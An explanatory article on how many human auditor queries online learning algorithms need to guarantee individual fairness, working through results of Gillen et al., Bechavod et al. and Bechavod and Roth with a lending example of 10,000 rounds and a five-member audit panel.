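# How many audits a fairness guarantee needs in systems that decide round after round

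## Decisions in rounds, auditors, and what a fairness guarantee promises

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. Most work in the field trains a model on a fixed set of past cases and measures how it treats different people. But many real systems keep making decisions while conditions change. A lender receives applications every week, adjusts its model as borrowers repay or default, and sees applicants in June who differ greatly from those in January. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, lists some reasons for such changes: applicants alter their details to suit the policy they expect, the economy shifts, and a loan granted today affects what the borrower can repay later.

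One way to keep such a system fair is to have human auditors review its decisions and report those they judge unfair. A learning algorithm then uses the reports to correct the policy. Auditors' time is scarce, so it matters how often they have to be asked before a fairness guarantee holds. The answer depends on what is guaranteed and on what counts as asking.

### A lender with 10,000 rounds

For example, a lender might decide on applicants in batches, with each batch counting as one round. Over T = 10,000 rounds with k = 20 applicants each, it decides on 200,000 people. At one batch an hour, day and night, this takes about fourteen months. A panel of m = 5 auditors looks at every batch, and a fixed rule combines their five reports into one answer.

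In each round, the lender puts a policy in force, 20 applicants arrive, and the policy gives each of them a probability of approval. The auditors see the applicants and the probabilities, and report any objections. The lender then finds out who repays, but only among the applicants it approved. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, stress that this is awkward because the lender never sees its error when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Finally, the learner, the algorithm that updates the policy, uses the repayments and the reports to pick the policy for the next round.

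A policy here is a random choice among yes-or-no rules. Suppose the lender uses a generous rule with probability 0.4, a stricter rule with probability 0.4 and a very strict one with probability 0.2. An applicant who passes the first two rules but fails the third is approved with probability 0.8, and one who passes only the generous rule is approved with probability 0.4. The usual notation is π for the policy, x for an applicant's features (income, debts, repayment history) and π(x) for the approval probability.

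### Group fairness and individual fairness

Group fairness compares averages between groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires the lender to approve nearly the same share of applicants in each group, such as men and women. A variant, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. A lender with one-sided feedback cannot compute those rates from its own records.

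Fairness requirements based on averages are open to abuse. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a decision-maker who meets statistical parity by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group, and later cites their poor results as a reason to stop serving the group. Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups. They propose individual fairness instead, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. They measure similarity with a distance d(x, x′) between any two people, which is close to 0 if the two are nearly alike for that task and close to 1 if they are very different. The policy is fair if no two people's chances differ by more than the distance between them. For a yes-or-no decision, this means |π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair.

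Work on auditing adds some slack, because no one expects an auditor to notice a hair's breadth. A policy has an α-violation on a pair when

π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α

where α is the tolerance and x is the person with the better chance.

Suppose two applicants in the same batch both want $15,000 and have clean repayment records. One earns $52,000 as an employee and has an approval probability of 0.8; the other earns $49,000 from self-employment and has an approval probability of 0.4. An auditor allows a gap equal to the distance between the applicants plus α, which is 0.05 here. One auditor considers the two nearly equivalent, at a distance of 0.10, and objects because the gap of 0.40 exceeds the allowance of 0.15. A colleague who thinks self-employed income is much less certain puts the distance at 0.38, which raises the allowance to 0.43, and doesn't object. Neither is mistaken. They judge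 similarity differently, and the panel's voting rule settles the disagreement.

The formula is also the reason for using a lottery. Under a yes-or-no rule, every approval probability is 0 or 1, so any two applicants on opposite sides of the cutoff have a gap of 1. With α = 0.05, that gap is a violation unless the distance between them is at least 0.95. A hard cutoff is therefore unfair to nearly everyone who falls just short of it, whereas randomizing lets approval probabilities fall gradually.

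The definition concerns probabilities rather than outcomes, so the auditors have to see those probabilities. In the work on rounds, it also applies only within a round. If the employee had applied on Monday and the self-employed applicant on Tuesday, nobody would have compared them. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) defend this choice by arguing that a learner should be free to improve on decisions it made when it knew less. They add that if the constraint did apply across rounds, no algorithm could always keep both its errors and its violations under control.

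### Why anyone has to ask

If the lender had d as a table or a formula, it could check every pair itself and would need no auditors for this purpose. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a regulator would impose the distance or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. But they called access to it "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework", and later researchers have mostly accepted that assessment.

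Gillen and colleagues point out that if a lender uses existing credit scores to measure the distance between applicants, fairness coincides with what the lender is trying to predict. People may want the two to differ, for instance by leaving out traits that no one can change, such as age or race. Few could write down a distance that expresses such a view. Gillen and colleagues therefore assumed a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" and can identify pairs of applicants who got unequal treatment without quantifying it.

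They still assumed that the hidden distance had a particular mathematical form, a weighted straight-line distance between feature lists. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, dropped that assumption and required only that the auditor's distance d be non-negative and symmetric. An auditor may therefore judge A close to B and B close to C but A far from C, as people often do, even though no true metric allows it. Their auditor also has less to do, since it needs to report only one violating pair even when several exist.

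Such easy questions produce answers with little information. When the first auditor objects to the pair above, the lender learns that 0.40 exceeds d + 0.05, so d is below 0.35, but it does not learn that d is 0.10. If it narrows the gap to 0.20 for a similar pair, the auditor will object again, which the lender could not have predicted from the first report. Bechavod makes this point with the same two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4. The limited information in each answer is a large part of why learning from auditors takes many rounds.

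### Regret, or fairness at what cost

A system can trivially satisfy every auditor by approving everyone with probability one half. All gaps are then zero, so no distance can produce a violation. A fairness guarantee therefore means little without a statement about accuracy, which in this literature is a bound on regret.

Regret is the learner's total error over all T rounds minus the total error of the best single policy that would have been fair in every round. Error is the expected number of wrong decisions, counting both loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. If the lender makes 31,000 errors on its 200,000 applicants and the best fair policy would have made 30,000, the regret is 1,000, or an average of one extra error every ten rounds. Nobody can know the best fair policy in advance, because it depends on which applicants arrive and what the auditors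 think of them.

The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret equaled the square root of T, it would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

Regret can also be negative, since the learner may change its policy every round while the benchmark it is compared with must use the same policy throughout. Bechavod shows that negative regret can hide unfairness. If an algorithm controls only the sum of its errors and its unfairness, its accuracy can offset its violations, and it may violate fairness in every round while its combined score looks fine. Researchers therefore want separate bounds on regret and on violations.

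### Three kinds of guarantee

The standard fairness guarantee for a system that learns as it goes is a ceiling on the number of rounds with a violation. Bechavod and colleagues score a round 1 if the policy has an α-violation on at least one pair in the batch, and 0 otherwise, and require the total to grow sublinearly with the number of rounds. Such a ceiling is attractive because it can hold for any sequence of applicants, even one that an adversary picks. But if a lender has a ceiling of 1,000 bad rounds, each may contain anywhere from one to 190 violating pairs, and the bad rounds need not all come early.

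The constants in a bound also matter. Gillen and colleagues bound the number of bad rounds by a quantity proportional to k²n² times a logarithm, where n is the number of features per applicant. This is a very strong result in the long run, but with k = 20 applicants and n = 10 features, k²n² is already 40,000. The lender has only 10,000 rounds, so the bound doesn't yet limit how many of them can be bad.

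Other results concern a population. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assume that the distance between applicants is known and that applicants are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They require the chance of a violation between two randomly drawn people to be at most some small β. They also allow a small probability δ that the whole guarantee fails, for example because the training sample is unrepresentative. They acknowledge that particular individuals and small groups may still face discrimination under this guarantee.

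Suppose β is 1 percent and the lender treats some group unfairly relative to everyone outside it. If the group makes up 0.5 percent of applicants, the share of random pairs with one member inside and one outside is 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, just under 1 percent. The lender could therefore mistreat 1,000 of its 200,000 applicants and still keep its promise.

The same policy looks much worse when one counts rounds. A batch of 20 contains at least one of these people about 9.5 percent of the time, or in about 950 rounds out of 10,000. Any policy for which 1 percent of random pairs are violations must produce a violation in at least 9.6 percent of batches, because each batch can be split into ten separate pairs, a step that Bechavod and colleagues use in one of their proofs. A promise of "99 percent fair" about pairs therefore allows a violation in about one round in ten. Conversely, Bechavod and colleagues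 show that a limit on bad rounds yields a bound on pair violations for the average of all the policies the lender used, provided that applicants come from a fixed distribution.

A statistical test instead gives a verdict on a system as it stands, usually about a group statistic, with a stated probability of error. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) consider an outside auditor of a credit model and a regulator who tolerates a gap of at most δ between two groups' approval rates (this δ is unrelated to the failure probability above). The auditor submits profiles one at a time, observes the decisions and stops once the evidence for compliance or for violation is strong enough. A test with an error probability of 5 percent would find a compliant lender in violation at most one time in twenty. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim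 such a bound for their own procedure, because they treat its stopping thresholds as operational settings. They also find that the procedure often reaches no verdict within a realistic budget when a model's gap is near the tolerance. Even an exact test would not cover the lender's next policy.

### What counts as one query

Papers on these topics report a "number of queries", but the phrase refers to very different amounts of work. These are the figures for the lender if the panel looks at every round.

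| Unit | How it arises | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds audited | one request to the panel per round | 10,000 |
| Auditor reports | 5 auditors in each round | 50,000 |
| Pairs to compare | 190 per auditor per round | 9.5 million |
| Single decisions inspected | 20 per round | 200,000, or 1 million if each auditor's look counts |
| Optimization-oracle calls | computing inside the learner | no audits at all |

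The 190 is the number of ways to choose two people out of 20. Bechavod writes k² constraints per round, which would be 400, because it counts each pair in both directions and includes each applicant paired with herself. An auditor who names a single violating pair may find it at once. To report honestly that there is none, she must in principle consider all 190 pairs, although she can skip any pair whose probabilities are within α of each other, since no distance could make that a violation.

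Gillen and colleagues use two units in one paper. Their formal fairness loss counts violating pairs, while their main theorem bounds the number of rounds. In external audits, "query" has a different meaning, because the auditor is the one asking. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes auditors who send queries to the model and analyse its responses. For Pitsiorlas and colleagues, too, a query is one input profile and the output the model returns.

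Optimization-oracle calls are the most likely source of confusion, because the literature also counts them per round. In each call, the learner runs an ordinary training routine once. According to Bechavod, earlier algorithms needed T calls in every round, which comes to 100 million for the lender. When the lender can see every applicant's outcome, the number of calls the newer algorithm needs depends mainly on the tolerance α and hardly on T. That may save a great deal of computing, but the panel still answers one query in every round.

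A method that needs 10,000 queries may require more work from auditors than one that needs 200,000, if the first figure counts panel requests, each involving up to 950 comparisons, and the second counts single decisions. Comparing two methods requires first converting both figures to the same unit.

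## Asking one auditor in every round

Research on learning from a fairness auditor began with Gillen and colleagues. They made strong assumptions about the auditor and the form of the distance, which let them prove a bound on violations that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T. Bechavod and colleagues dropped most of those assumptions and obtained a bound that grows, but more slowly than T. In both cases, one auditor looks at every round.

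### Searching for a hidden distance

In the setting that Gillen and colleagues study, k applicants arrive in each round and the lender approves one by lottery. The expected profit from an applicant is a weighted sum of her features. The weights are fixed but unknown to the lender, which sees a profit or loss only for the applicants it approves. The results hold for any sequence of applicants, and an appendix extends them to a lender that may approve any number in each round.

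The auditor judges similarity by a Mahalanobis distance, which first transforms the features and then measures the straight-line distance between the results:

d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖

The matrix A represents the auditor's view of what matters. It can stretch income, shrink the length of the repayment history, merge two features into one score or ignore age altogether. The lender doesn't know A. Squaring the distance makes it easier to learn, because

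d(x, x′)² = Σ Gᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where G = AᵀA.

For any given pair, the lender knows the differences between the features, so the only unknowns are the n² entries of G. With n = 10 features, that makes 100 numbers. (Gillen and colleagues write d for the number of features; here d is always the distance.)

A round then runs as follows.

1. The learner guesses the distance for every pair of applicants in the batch.
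2. It computes the selection probabilities with the highest estimated profit, subject to the condition that no pair's gap exceeds the guessed distance.
3. The auditor reports every pair whose gap exceeds the true distance. She must find them all, and she has no tolerance.
4. For each reported pair, the learner concludes that its guess was too large. If the auditor left a pair alone although its gap was as wide as the guess allowed, the guess was not too large. If the gap was narrower than the guess allowed and she didn't object, the learner can conclude nothing about the guess.

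Suppose the employee and the self-employed applicant from the earlier example return in every round, and the auditor puts the distance between them at 0.10. The lender wants to favour the employee as much as the auditor allows. It first guesses a distance of 0.40, then 0.20, and the auditor objects both times. She doesn't object to its third guess, 0.10, but she does object to its fourth, 0.15. After four rounds, the lender knows that the distance is at least 0.10 and less than 0.15.

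Real applicants don't come back, but the distances between new applicants depend on the same 100 numbers, so an answer about one pair helps with the next. Gillen and colleagues use a method by Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu that extends this kind of search to many unknowns. With m unknowns, it makes at most on the order of m log(m/ε) guesses that are off by more than ε. The learner runs a separate copy of the method for each of the 190 pairs of places in the batch. All copies search for the same G but don't share results, so the bound for one copy has to be multiplied by 190.

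The learner has to make money as well as learn the distances, and these goals conflict. To learn quickly, it should test the middle of the range of distances that are still possible, so that every mistake rules out a good part of the range. To earn as much as possible, it should assume the most permissive distance, but a mistake at the edge of the range may rule out very little. Gillen and colleagues resolve the conflict by being optimistic only about profits and leaving the distances to the search method. An objection then always shows that a guess was too large. If a guess is too small and constrains the learner, the learner loses profit but corrects the guess when the auditor doesn't object. If all the guesses that constrain the learner are nearly right, it loses little. The learner never finds out which of these last two situations it is in.

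### A ceiling of 184,000 in a run of 10,000 rounds

The resulting ceiling on the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is

O(k²n² log(n/ε)).

T doesn't appear in it. If the lender ran for a million years, the ceiling would be the same.

For the lender's 20 applicants and 10 features, k²n² is 40,000, which already exceeds the 10,000 rounds. With ε = 0.1 and constants omitted, the logarithm multiplies this by 4.6, raising the ceiling to about 184,000. At one batch an hour, the lender would take 21 years to reach that many rounds. With five applicants per batch and three features, the same formula gives a ceiling of only about 770.

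The formal theorem is somewhat stronger than this comparison suggests, because it bounds the total number of violating pairs over all rounds. A ceiling of 184,000 is useless as a limit on the lender's 10,000 rounds, but those rounds contain 1.9 million pairs, so it would limit violations to just under 10 percent of pairs.

Low regret requires a much smaller ε. The regret bound contains the term k³εT, which is 8 million for ε = 0.1, far more than the 10,000 that a lender selecting one applicant per round can lose at most in the theorem's units. Gillen and colleagues therefore set ε to 1/(k³T), or one eighty-millionth in the example. For large T, regret then grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate. But the smaller ε raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 20.5 and the ceiling on violations to about 820,000.

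### An auditor who names one pair

Gillen and colleagues left open what happens if the auditor reports only some of the violations, or if her answers don't fit any metric. Bechavod and colleagues answered both questions with their auditor, who only has to name one violating pair and needs no true metric. She may pick any violating pair, even the one the learner learns least from, and the distance she uses can change from round to round.

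An auditor who keeps changing her mind still weakens the benchmark, because the best fixed policy has to be fair in each round by that round's standard. If the standards swing widely, few policies meet all of them, and those that do may treat everyone nearly alike. Low regret against such a benchmark is then a weak guarantee.

The lender's profits also no longer need to be a weighted sum of features. Its lottery can be over any finite collection H of yes-or-no rules, as long as one of them treats everybody the same. The setting is less realistic than before in one respect, because the lender sees whether each applicant would have repaid, even those it refused. Bechavod and Roth later removed this requirement.

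### Turning an objection into training examples

The learner converts each objection into artificial training examples, without trying to work out the distance. It passes these and the real examples to an ordinary online learning algorithm that has no built-in fairness requirement. If the auditor objects that x did too well compared with x′, the learner adds C copies of x labelled "defaults" and C copies of x′ labelled "repays".

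The lottery over three rules from the earlier example shows the effect most clearly. The generous rule approves the employee and the self-employed applicant, the stricter rule approves only the employee, and the very strict rule refuses both. The auditor objects to the gap between the employee's 0.8 chance of approval and the self-employed applicant's 0.4, so the learner adds copies of the employee labelled as a defaulter and copies of the self-employed applicant labelled as a repayer.

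| Rule | Probability | Employee, labelled "defaults" | Self-employed, labelled "repays" | Errors per pair of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.4 | approves: wrong | approves: right | 1 |
| Stricter | 0.4 | approves: wrong | refuses: wrong | 2 |
| Very strict | 0.2 | refuses: right | refuses: wrong | 1 |

The stricter rule is the only one that separates the two applicants, and it makes twice as many errors as the others. A learner that tries to avoid errors will use it less often, and the gap will shrink. In general, the expected number of errors on the artificial examples is

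C·π(x) + C·(1 − π(x′)) = C + C·(π(x) − π(x′)).

The first C is the same for every policy, so what remains is the gap multiplied by C. When the auditor has no objection, the learner adds an arbitrary person equally often with each label. These copies cancel out and only keep the batch size constant.

The artificial examples don't specify how large a gap the auditor would accept. The penalty therefore keeps falling after the gap is fair, and falls further if the self-employed applicant overtakes the employee. Only the real repayment data and the auditor's later objections keep the learner from overcorrecting.

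### How much weight unfairness needs

The number of copies, C, determines how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy. If C is too low, the learner may keep an accurate but unfair policy despite the penalty. If C is too high, the artificial examples far outweigh the real ones, and the guarantees for both accuracy and fairness get weaker.

Bechavod and colleagues find the right size for C by comparing the learner with a benchmark policy that is fair at a slightly stricter tolerance, α − ε, than the auditor's tolerance, α. (Gillen and colleagues used ε for the size of violation that counts.) When the auditor objects to a pair, the learner's gap on that pair is larger than d + α, while the benchmark's is at most d + α − ε. The learner does worse than the benchmark by at least Cε on the artificial examples, and can do better by at most k errors on the k real applicants. If C is at least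 (k + 1)/ε, the learner does worse overall by at least one error in every round with a violation.

An ordinary online learner guarantees that its total error won't be much higher than that of any fixed policy. If each violation adds at least one error to that total, the learner can't commit many violations.

In the example, α is 0.05, so ε can be at most 0.05 and C has to be at least 420. Each batch of 20 real applicants then comes with 840 artificial ones.

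Two online learners fit into this scheme. Exponential weights starts with equal weight on every rule in H and, after each round, reduces each rule's weight according to its errors. It has to update every rule in every round, which is impractical for large collections. Context-FTPL avoids this by adding random noise examples to the history and calling an ordinary training routine. It needs a small set of s people, known in advance, on whom any two different rules disagree at least once. The theorems in the body of the paper give these ceilings, each of which applies both to regret and to the number of rounds with a violation:

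- exponential weights: (C + k)·√(T ln|H|)
- Context-FTPL: of the order (sk/ε)^(3/4)·√(T log|H|)

The factors in front of √T matter for a lender of ordinary size. With three rules, the ceiling for exponential weights is about 46,000 rounds when T = 10,000. It falls below T only after about 213,000 rounds, or 24 years of hourly batches. With 1,000 rules, that takes 1.3 million rounds.

The learner changes slowly because it takes small steps. With the learning rate in the theorem and the errors scaled to between 0 and 1, one objection lowers the weight of the stricter rule by about 1 percent relative to the other two. If the same two applicants came back in every round and real repayments played no role, the auditor would have to object about 130 times before the gap fell from 0.40 to the 0.15 she allows. Larger steps would correct this pair sooner but would also let an adversary push the learner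 back and forth.

### Where √T holds and where T^(7/9) does

The literature gives two different rates for the efficient algorithm. In the 2020 conference version, Bechavod and colleagues report roughly √T for both algorithms, covering both regret and the number of rounds with a violation, and their theorems agree. But Bechavod, writing alone in 2024, gives the efficient algorithm's rate as T^(7/9) for both quantities. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the first rate gives 100 rounds with a violation and the second about 1,290.

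Both rates refer to rounds with at least one violation, however many pairs are involved, but they differ in an assumption.

The proof in the conference version contained a mistake, which Bechavod and colleagues acknowledge in a corrected version of January 2022. The original argument counted how far the learner falls behind the benchmark in rounds with a violation and ignored all other rounds. This works only if the learner doesn't get ahead of the benchmark in those other rounds, but it can, just as its total regret can be negative. If the learner makes half an error fewer than the benchmark in each of 9,000 rounds without a violation, it gets 4,500 errors ahead, which can offset up to 4,500 additional rounds with a violation.

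The corrected theorem includes this credit. Let R be the learner's regret counted only over the rounds without a violation. The ceiling on bad rounds is then the old ceiling minus R, so a negative R raises it. Bechavod and colleagues then assume that R is at least zero, so the √T ceiling holds for both exponential weights and Context-FTPL. They argue that R is unlikely to be very negative if the batches resemble one another, or if the auditor's idea of fairness fits well with accurate prediction. Both conditions are plausible for many lenders, but neither is certain when the economy shifts or applicants adapt to the policy.

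A lemma by Bechavod and Roth shows what happens without the assumption. It states that

Cε × (rounds with a violation) + regret ≤ regret on real and artificial examples together.

Regret can be as low as −kT if the learner makes no errors and the benchmark gets everyone wrong. With C = 420 and ε = 0.05, the lemma then allows violations in 95 percent of rounds, even before adding the term on the right. The only remedy is to let C grow with T, which worsens the regret bound. For exponential weights, the best balance is to make C proportional to T^(1/4), and both bounds then grow as T^(3/4).

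Something similar probably explains the T^(7/9). Bechavod describes the number of artificial examples as a compromise between having enough to punish unfairness and having so many that the larger batches weaken the bounds, though he doesn't derive the figure. He states the rate without a condition on R. He also notes that the efficient algorithm can only sample from its own policy and has to estimate the probabilities it shows to the auditor, whereas the √T theorem treats them as known. A lender that can't vouch for R should therefore plan on T^(7/9) for this algorithm, or use Bechavod's faster one.

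### Applicants from a fixed population

All of this holds for applicants who arrive in any order. If they instead come independently from one fixed distribution, the lender can eventually stop learning and keep a policy that is fair to most future pairs. Bechavod and colleagues prove this for the average of all the policies used so far, which approves each applicant with the mean of the probabilities she would have received in the T rounds.

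Averaging policies can spread unfairness to more pairs of people. In one example, the auditor considers A identical to B and B identical to C, but thinks A and C have nothing in common. One policy approves only A, which is unfair to B. Another approves A and B, which is unfair to C. If the lender alternates between them, each policy violates fairness on one pair, but their average violates it on both, because it approves A with probability 1, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0. Over thousands of rounds, the average could come to violate fairness on every pair.

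Loosening the tolerance a little avoids this problem. The average policy can exceed the auditor's allowance on a pair by more than q/T only if at least q of the T policies have a violation on that pair. Suppose that T is 10,000 and that the policies have violations on 1 percent of pairs on average. With q = 1,000, the tolerance rises by 0.10. At most 10 percent of pairs can have 1,000 or more violating policies, so the average policy violates the looser tolerance on at most 10 percent of pairs.

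The T^(−1/4) rate follows from the same calculation. If the number of bad rounds grows as √T, their share falls as T^(−1/2), and the share of violating pairs falls at least as fast. The best choice of q makes the added tolerance equal to the remaining share of violating pairs, and both then fall as T^(−1/4), the square root of T^(−1/2). Halving that remaining share therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. With constants omitted, the requirements are as follows:

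| Basis of the guarantee | 10 percent of pairs | 5 percent of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rounds grow as √T (R at least zero) | 10,000 rounds | 160,000 rounds |
| Bad rounds grow as T^(7/9) | 1 billion rounds | 512 billion rounds |
| Distance known (Rothblum and Yona) | 10,000 people | 160,000 people |

The middle row applies the same argument to the slower rate, for which the share of violating pairs falls only as T^(−1/9). It shows how much the result depends on the assumption about R. That assumption is most plausible here, because batches from one population resemble one another if they are large enough.

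Even the top row is optimistic. For Context-FTPL, T^(−1/4) is multiplied by (sk/ε)^(3/8) even with the best choice of q, and by a larger factor in the paper's corollary. With s = 10, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the smaller factor is about 22. Since the share falls only with the fourth root of T, the lender would need about 250,000 times as many rounds. The table shows how the requirement grows, but it is a poor guide to how many audits a real lender should buy.

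Rothblum and Yona reached the same fourth-power rate for a lender that has a formula for the distance. If a policy is fair on all pairs in a random sample, it is nearly fair on most pairs in the population, and the sample size has to grow as one over the fourth power of the permitted share. Bechavod and colleagues call it very surprising that they could match this rate with so little information. For every policy it considers, the lender with a formula can check all 50 million pairs in a sample of 10,000 people by computer, whereas an auditor's answer concerns only the policy in force when she gave it. The rates also use different units, because Rothblum and Yona count people and Bechavod and colleagues count rounds. With 20 applicants per round, 10,000 rounds involve 200,000 people and 10,000 requests to an auditor, while the lender with a formula makes no requests.

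### Few violations still take many audits

Both methods consult the auditor T times, even though the ceiling on violations is √T. The ceiling limits how often she objects, but someone has to look at every round to find out whether it deserves an objection.

The learner can't tell when it has finished learning. Gillen and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is limited, but the last one could come in round 300 or round 3 million. Even after 5,000 rounds without an objection, a new kind of applicant may expose an error that no earlier batch could have revealed. Gillen and colleagues note that if applicants come from a fixed distribution, a lender could explore first and then use what it has learned, but this would lead to higher regret and more violations.

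Clean rounds also take the auditor the most time, since the auditor must check all 190 pairs before honestly reporting "no violation". If the lender has √T bad rounds, or 100 out of 10,000, the other 9,900 require 1.88 million comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is more than 5,200 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work. Skipping pairs within the tolerance saves some of that time, but the auditor in the work of Gillen and colleagues has no tolerance and can skip only pairs with equal probabilities. As the policy improves, a larger share of rounds needs the full check because fewer end with a quick objection.

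A tired auditor would also make the system look fairer than it is. The proof by Bechavod and colleagues limits the number of rounds in which the auditor reports a violation, which equals the number of rounds that contain one only if she never misses any. When she overlooks an unfair pair, the round counts as clean and the learner adds no artificial examples to correct the unfairness.

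## One panel query per round

A single auditor can be tired or biased, and few lenders could find one person everyone trusts to judge fairness alone. Bechavod and Roth argue that people would more easily agree on a representative panel, so they replaced the single auditor with several who vote. The lender still makes one request per round, but m auditors now answer it.

### Voting on a pair

Each member has her own idea of similarity, so member i has her own distance dᵢ. The panel finds a violation on a pair if at least a share γ of its members object, that is, if

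π(x) − π(x′) > dᵢ(x, x′) + α for at least γm of the m members.

One member's objection is enough if γ is 1/m or less, while all members must object if γ is 1. The members can change from round to round, and the guarantees hold even if an adversary picks them.

Suppose the lender's panel consists of a consumer advocate, an ethicist, a lawyer, a credit analyst and a statistician. They look at the employee, whose approval probability is 0.8, and the self-employed applicant, whose approval probability is 0.4. The tolerance α is still 0.05.

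| Member | Distance | Objects to gaps above | Decides when the panel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer advocate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 objection (γ = 0.2) |
| Ethicist | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 objections (γ = 0.4) |
| Lawyer | 0.30 | 0.35 | 3 objections (γ = 0.6) |
| Credit analyst | 0.38 | 0.43 | 4 objections (γ = 0.8) |
| Statistician | 0.50 | 0.55 | 5 objections (γ = 1) |

The gap is 0.40, so the first three object. This counts as a violation if the panel requires three or fewer objections, but not if it requires four or five.

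### The pivotal member

The proof for a single auditor compares the learner's policy with the benchmark policy on the reported pair, and it requires the same distance to apply to both. Bechavod and Roth prove that a panel's vote also meets this requirement, even if one group of members objects to the learner's policy and a different group objects to the benchmark. On any given pair, the panel always decides as one particular member would.

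If the gap between the two applicants widened from 0 to 1, the advocate would object once it passed 0.15, the ethicist at 0.25 and the lawyer at 0.35. No member withdraws an objection as the gap widens further. The members therefore always object in the same order, so only six of the 32 conceivable combinations of votes can occur.

If the panel needs three objections, it has them exactly when the lawyer objects. The advocate and the ethicist are stricter than she is on this pair, so they object whenever she does, and the more lenient members object only if she does. The panel's verdict on this pair is therefore the lawyer's, whatever the policy. In general, the pivotal member is the one in position γm (rounded up) when the members are ordered from strictest to most lenient on a given pair.

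For two applicants who differ in age instead of employment, the order may be different and the statistician may be pivotal. The learner never identifies the pivotal panelist and doesn't need to, because the answer depends on the pair and the panel but not on the policy.

With this lemma, the proof for one auditor carries over, with the pivotal member's distance in place of the auditor's.

The number of panel members, m, doesn't appear in the proof or in the resulting bounds. Over 10,000 rounds, five auditors write 50,000 reports where one would write 10,000, but the bound on bad rounds has the same form. A bigger panel doesn't teach the learner any faster. It does make the standard of fairness depend less on one person's views, which is more valuable the more people disagree.

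The panel's standard can be inconsistent even if each member's is consistent. Suppose three auditors judge applicants A, B and C, and it takes two objections to establish a violation. One auditor thinks A and B are identical and C is different from both. Another thinks B and C are identical and A is different from both. The third thinks all three are identical. A majority insists on equal treatment for A and B, and for B and C, but not for A and C. The search method of Gillen and colleagues would fail on such a panel, but the proof by Bechavod and colleagues allows for judgements that don't fit any metric.

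### Rules other than a simple share

Bechavod extends the result to a much wider class of voting rules, which he calls monotone. These rules judge each pair only by the votes on that pair, and they judge every pair the same way. An additional objection can change "no violation" to "violation", but never the reverse.

One of his examples is a panel of five that finds a violation if one particular member objects or if at least four members do. If the ethicist has this privilege, she is pivotal for the employee and the self-employed applicant, because she objects well before four members have. If the statistician has it, the other four all object before he does, so the credit analyst is pivotal because hers is the fourth objection.

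The proof is the same as before. Members never withdraw objections as the gap widens, so under a monotone rule the verdict can switch only once, and the member whose objection triggers the switch is pivotal. For rules whose verdict never switches, Bechavod adds an imaginary auditor who sets every distance to 0 or every distance to 1.

By contrast, a rule that reports a violation when exactly one member objects isn't monotone. On this pair, a gap of 0.20 would count as a violation because only the advocate objects, but a gap of 0.30 would not, because the ethicist objects too. The lender could remove the violation by treating the self-employed applicant worse.

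### Changing γ without asking again

The members' task doesn't depend on γ. Each reports the pairs she objects to, and the lender counts the votes afterwards. Bechavod and Roth conclude that a lender can explore the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by varying γ, without asking the auditors for more feedback.

Suppose the lender has kept all 50,000 reports. With five members there are only five different thresholds, and the lender can recount the votes under each. The employee's pair, with three objections, counts as a violation under the first three thresholds but not the other two. The lender can then work out exactly how many of its 10,000 rounds were bad under each threshold.

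But the recount only covers the policies that the lender used. If the lender had required one objection instead of three from the start, the learner would have received more complaints and moved to policies with narrower gaps. The old votes are little help in judging those policies, since the advocate, who objected to a gap of 0.40, might accept 0.20. With a looser threshold, the gaps may widen, and a member who accepted 0.40 might object to 0.60. To find out how accurate it would have been under another γ, the lender generally has to run another learner and show the panel that learner's policies.

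The tolerance α is harder to change later. If a member objects at α = 0.05, the lender can't tell whether she would also have objected at 0.10, so the lender may need new queries even to redo the count for policies already used.

### When a member may name just one pair

Under a veto rule, each member can stop as soon as she finds a pair she objects to, because one such pair decides the panel's answer and the learner needs only one.

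Under most other rules, each panel member has to report every pair she objects to. Suppose the panel needs three objections, and all five members object to the gap between the employee and the self-employed applicant. Each also objects to a different second pair and reports only that one. The lender receives five pairs with one vote each, so the round counts as clean despite the panel's unanimous objection to the first pair. The learner adds no penalty, and the same thing can happen in the next round. Bechavod compares this to Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority's preferences are inconsistent although each voter's are not.

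The rule with one privileged member lets her name a single pair but requires the other four to list all their objections. The lender could also ask her first and consult the others only if she finds nothing.

Asking in sequence saves work under other rules too. If a violation takes three objections out of five, three acceptances clear a pair, and the other two members needn't check it. A round with no objections then requires 3 × 190 = 570 comparisons instead of 950. If a violation takes all five objections, one acceptance clears a pair, and 190 comparisons are enough. Under a veto rule, all five members have to check all 190 pairs in such a round. A veto rule therefore allows the shortest reports but needs the most checking in clean rounds, which should eventually make up most of the run. Stopping early leaves the votes incomplete, so the lender can't recount them later with a different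 γ.

### Why the panel shouldn't judge single samples

So far, the panel has seen the exact approval probabilities. The efficient learner can't supply them, because each run of its training routine on noisy data returns only one yes-or-no rule, drawn at random from the distribution over rules that makes up its policy.

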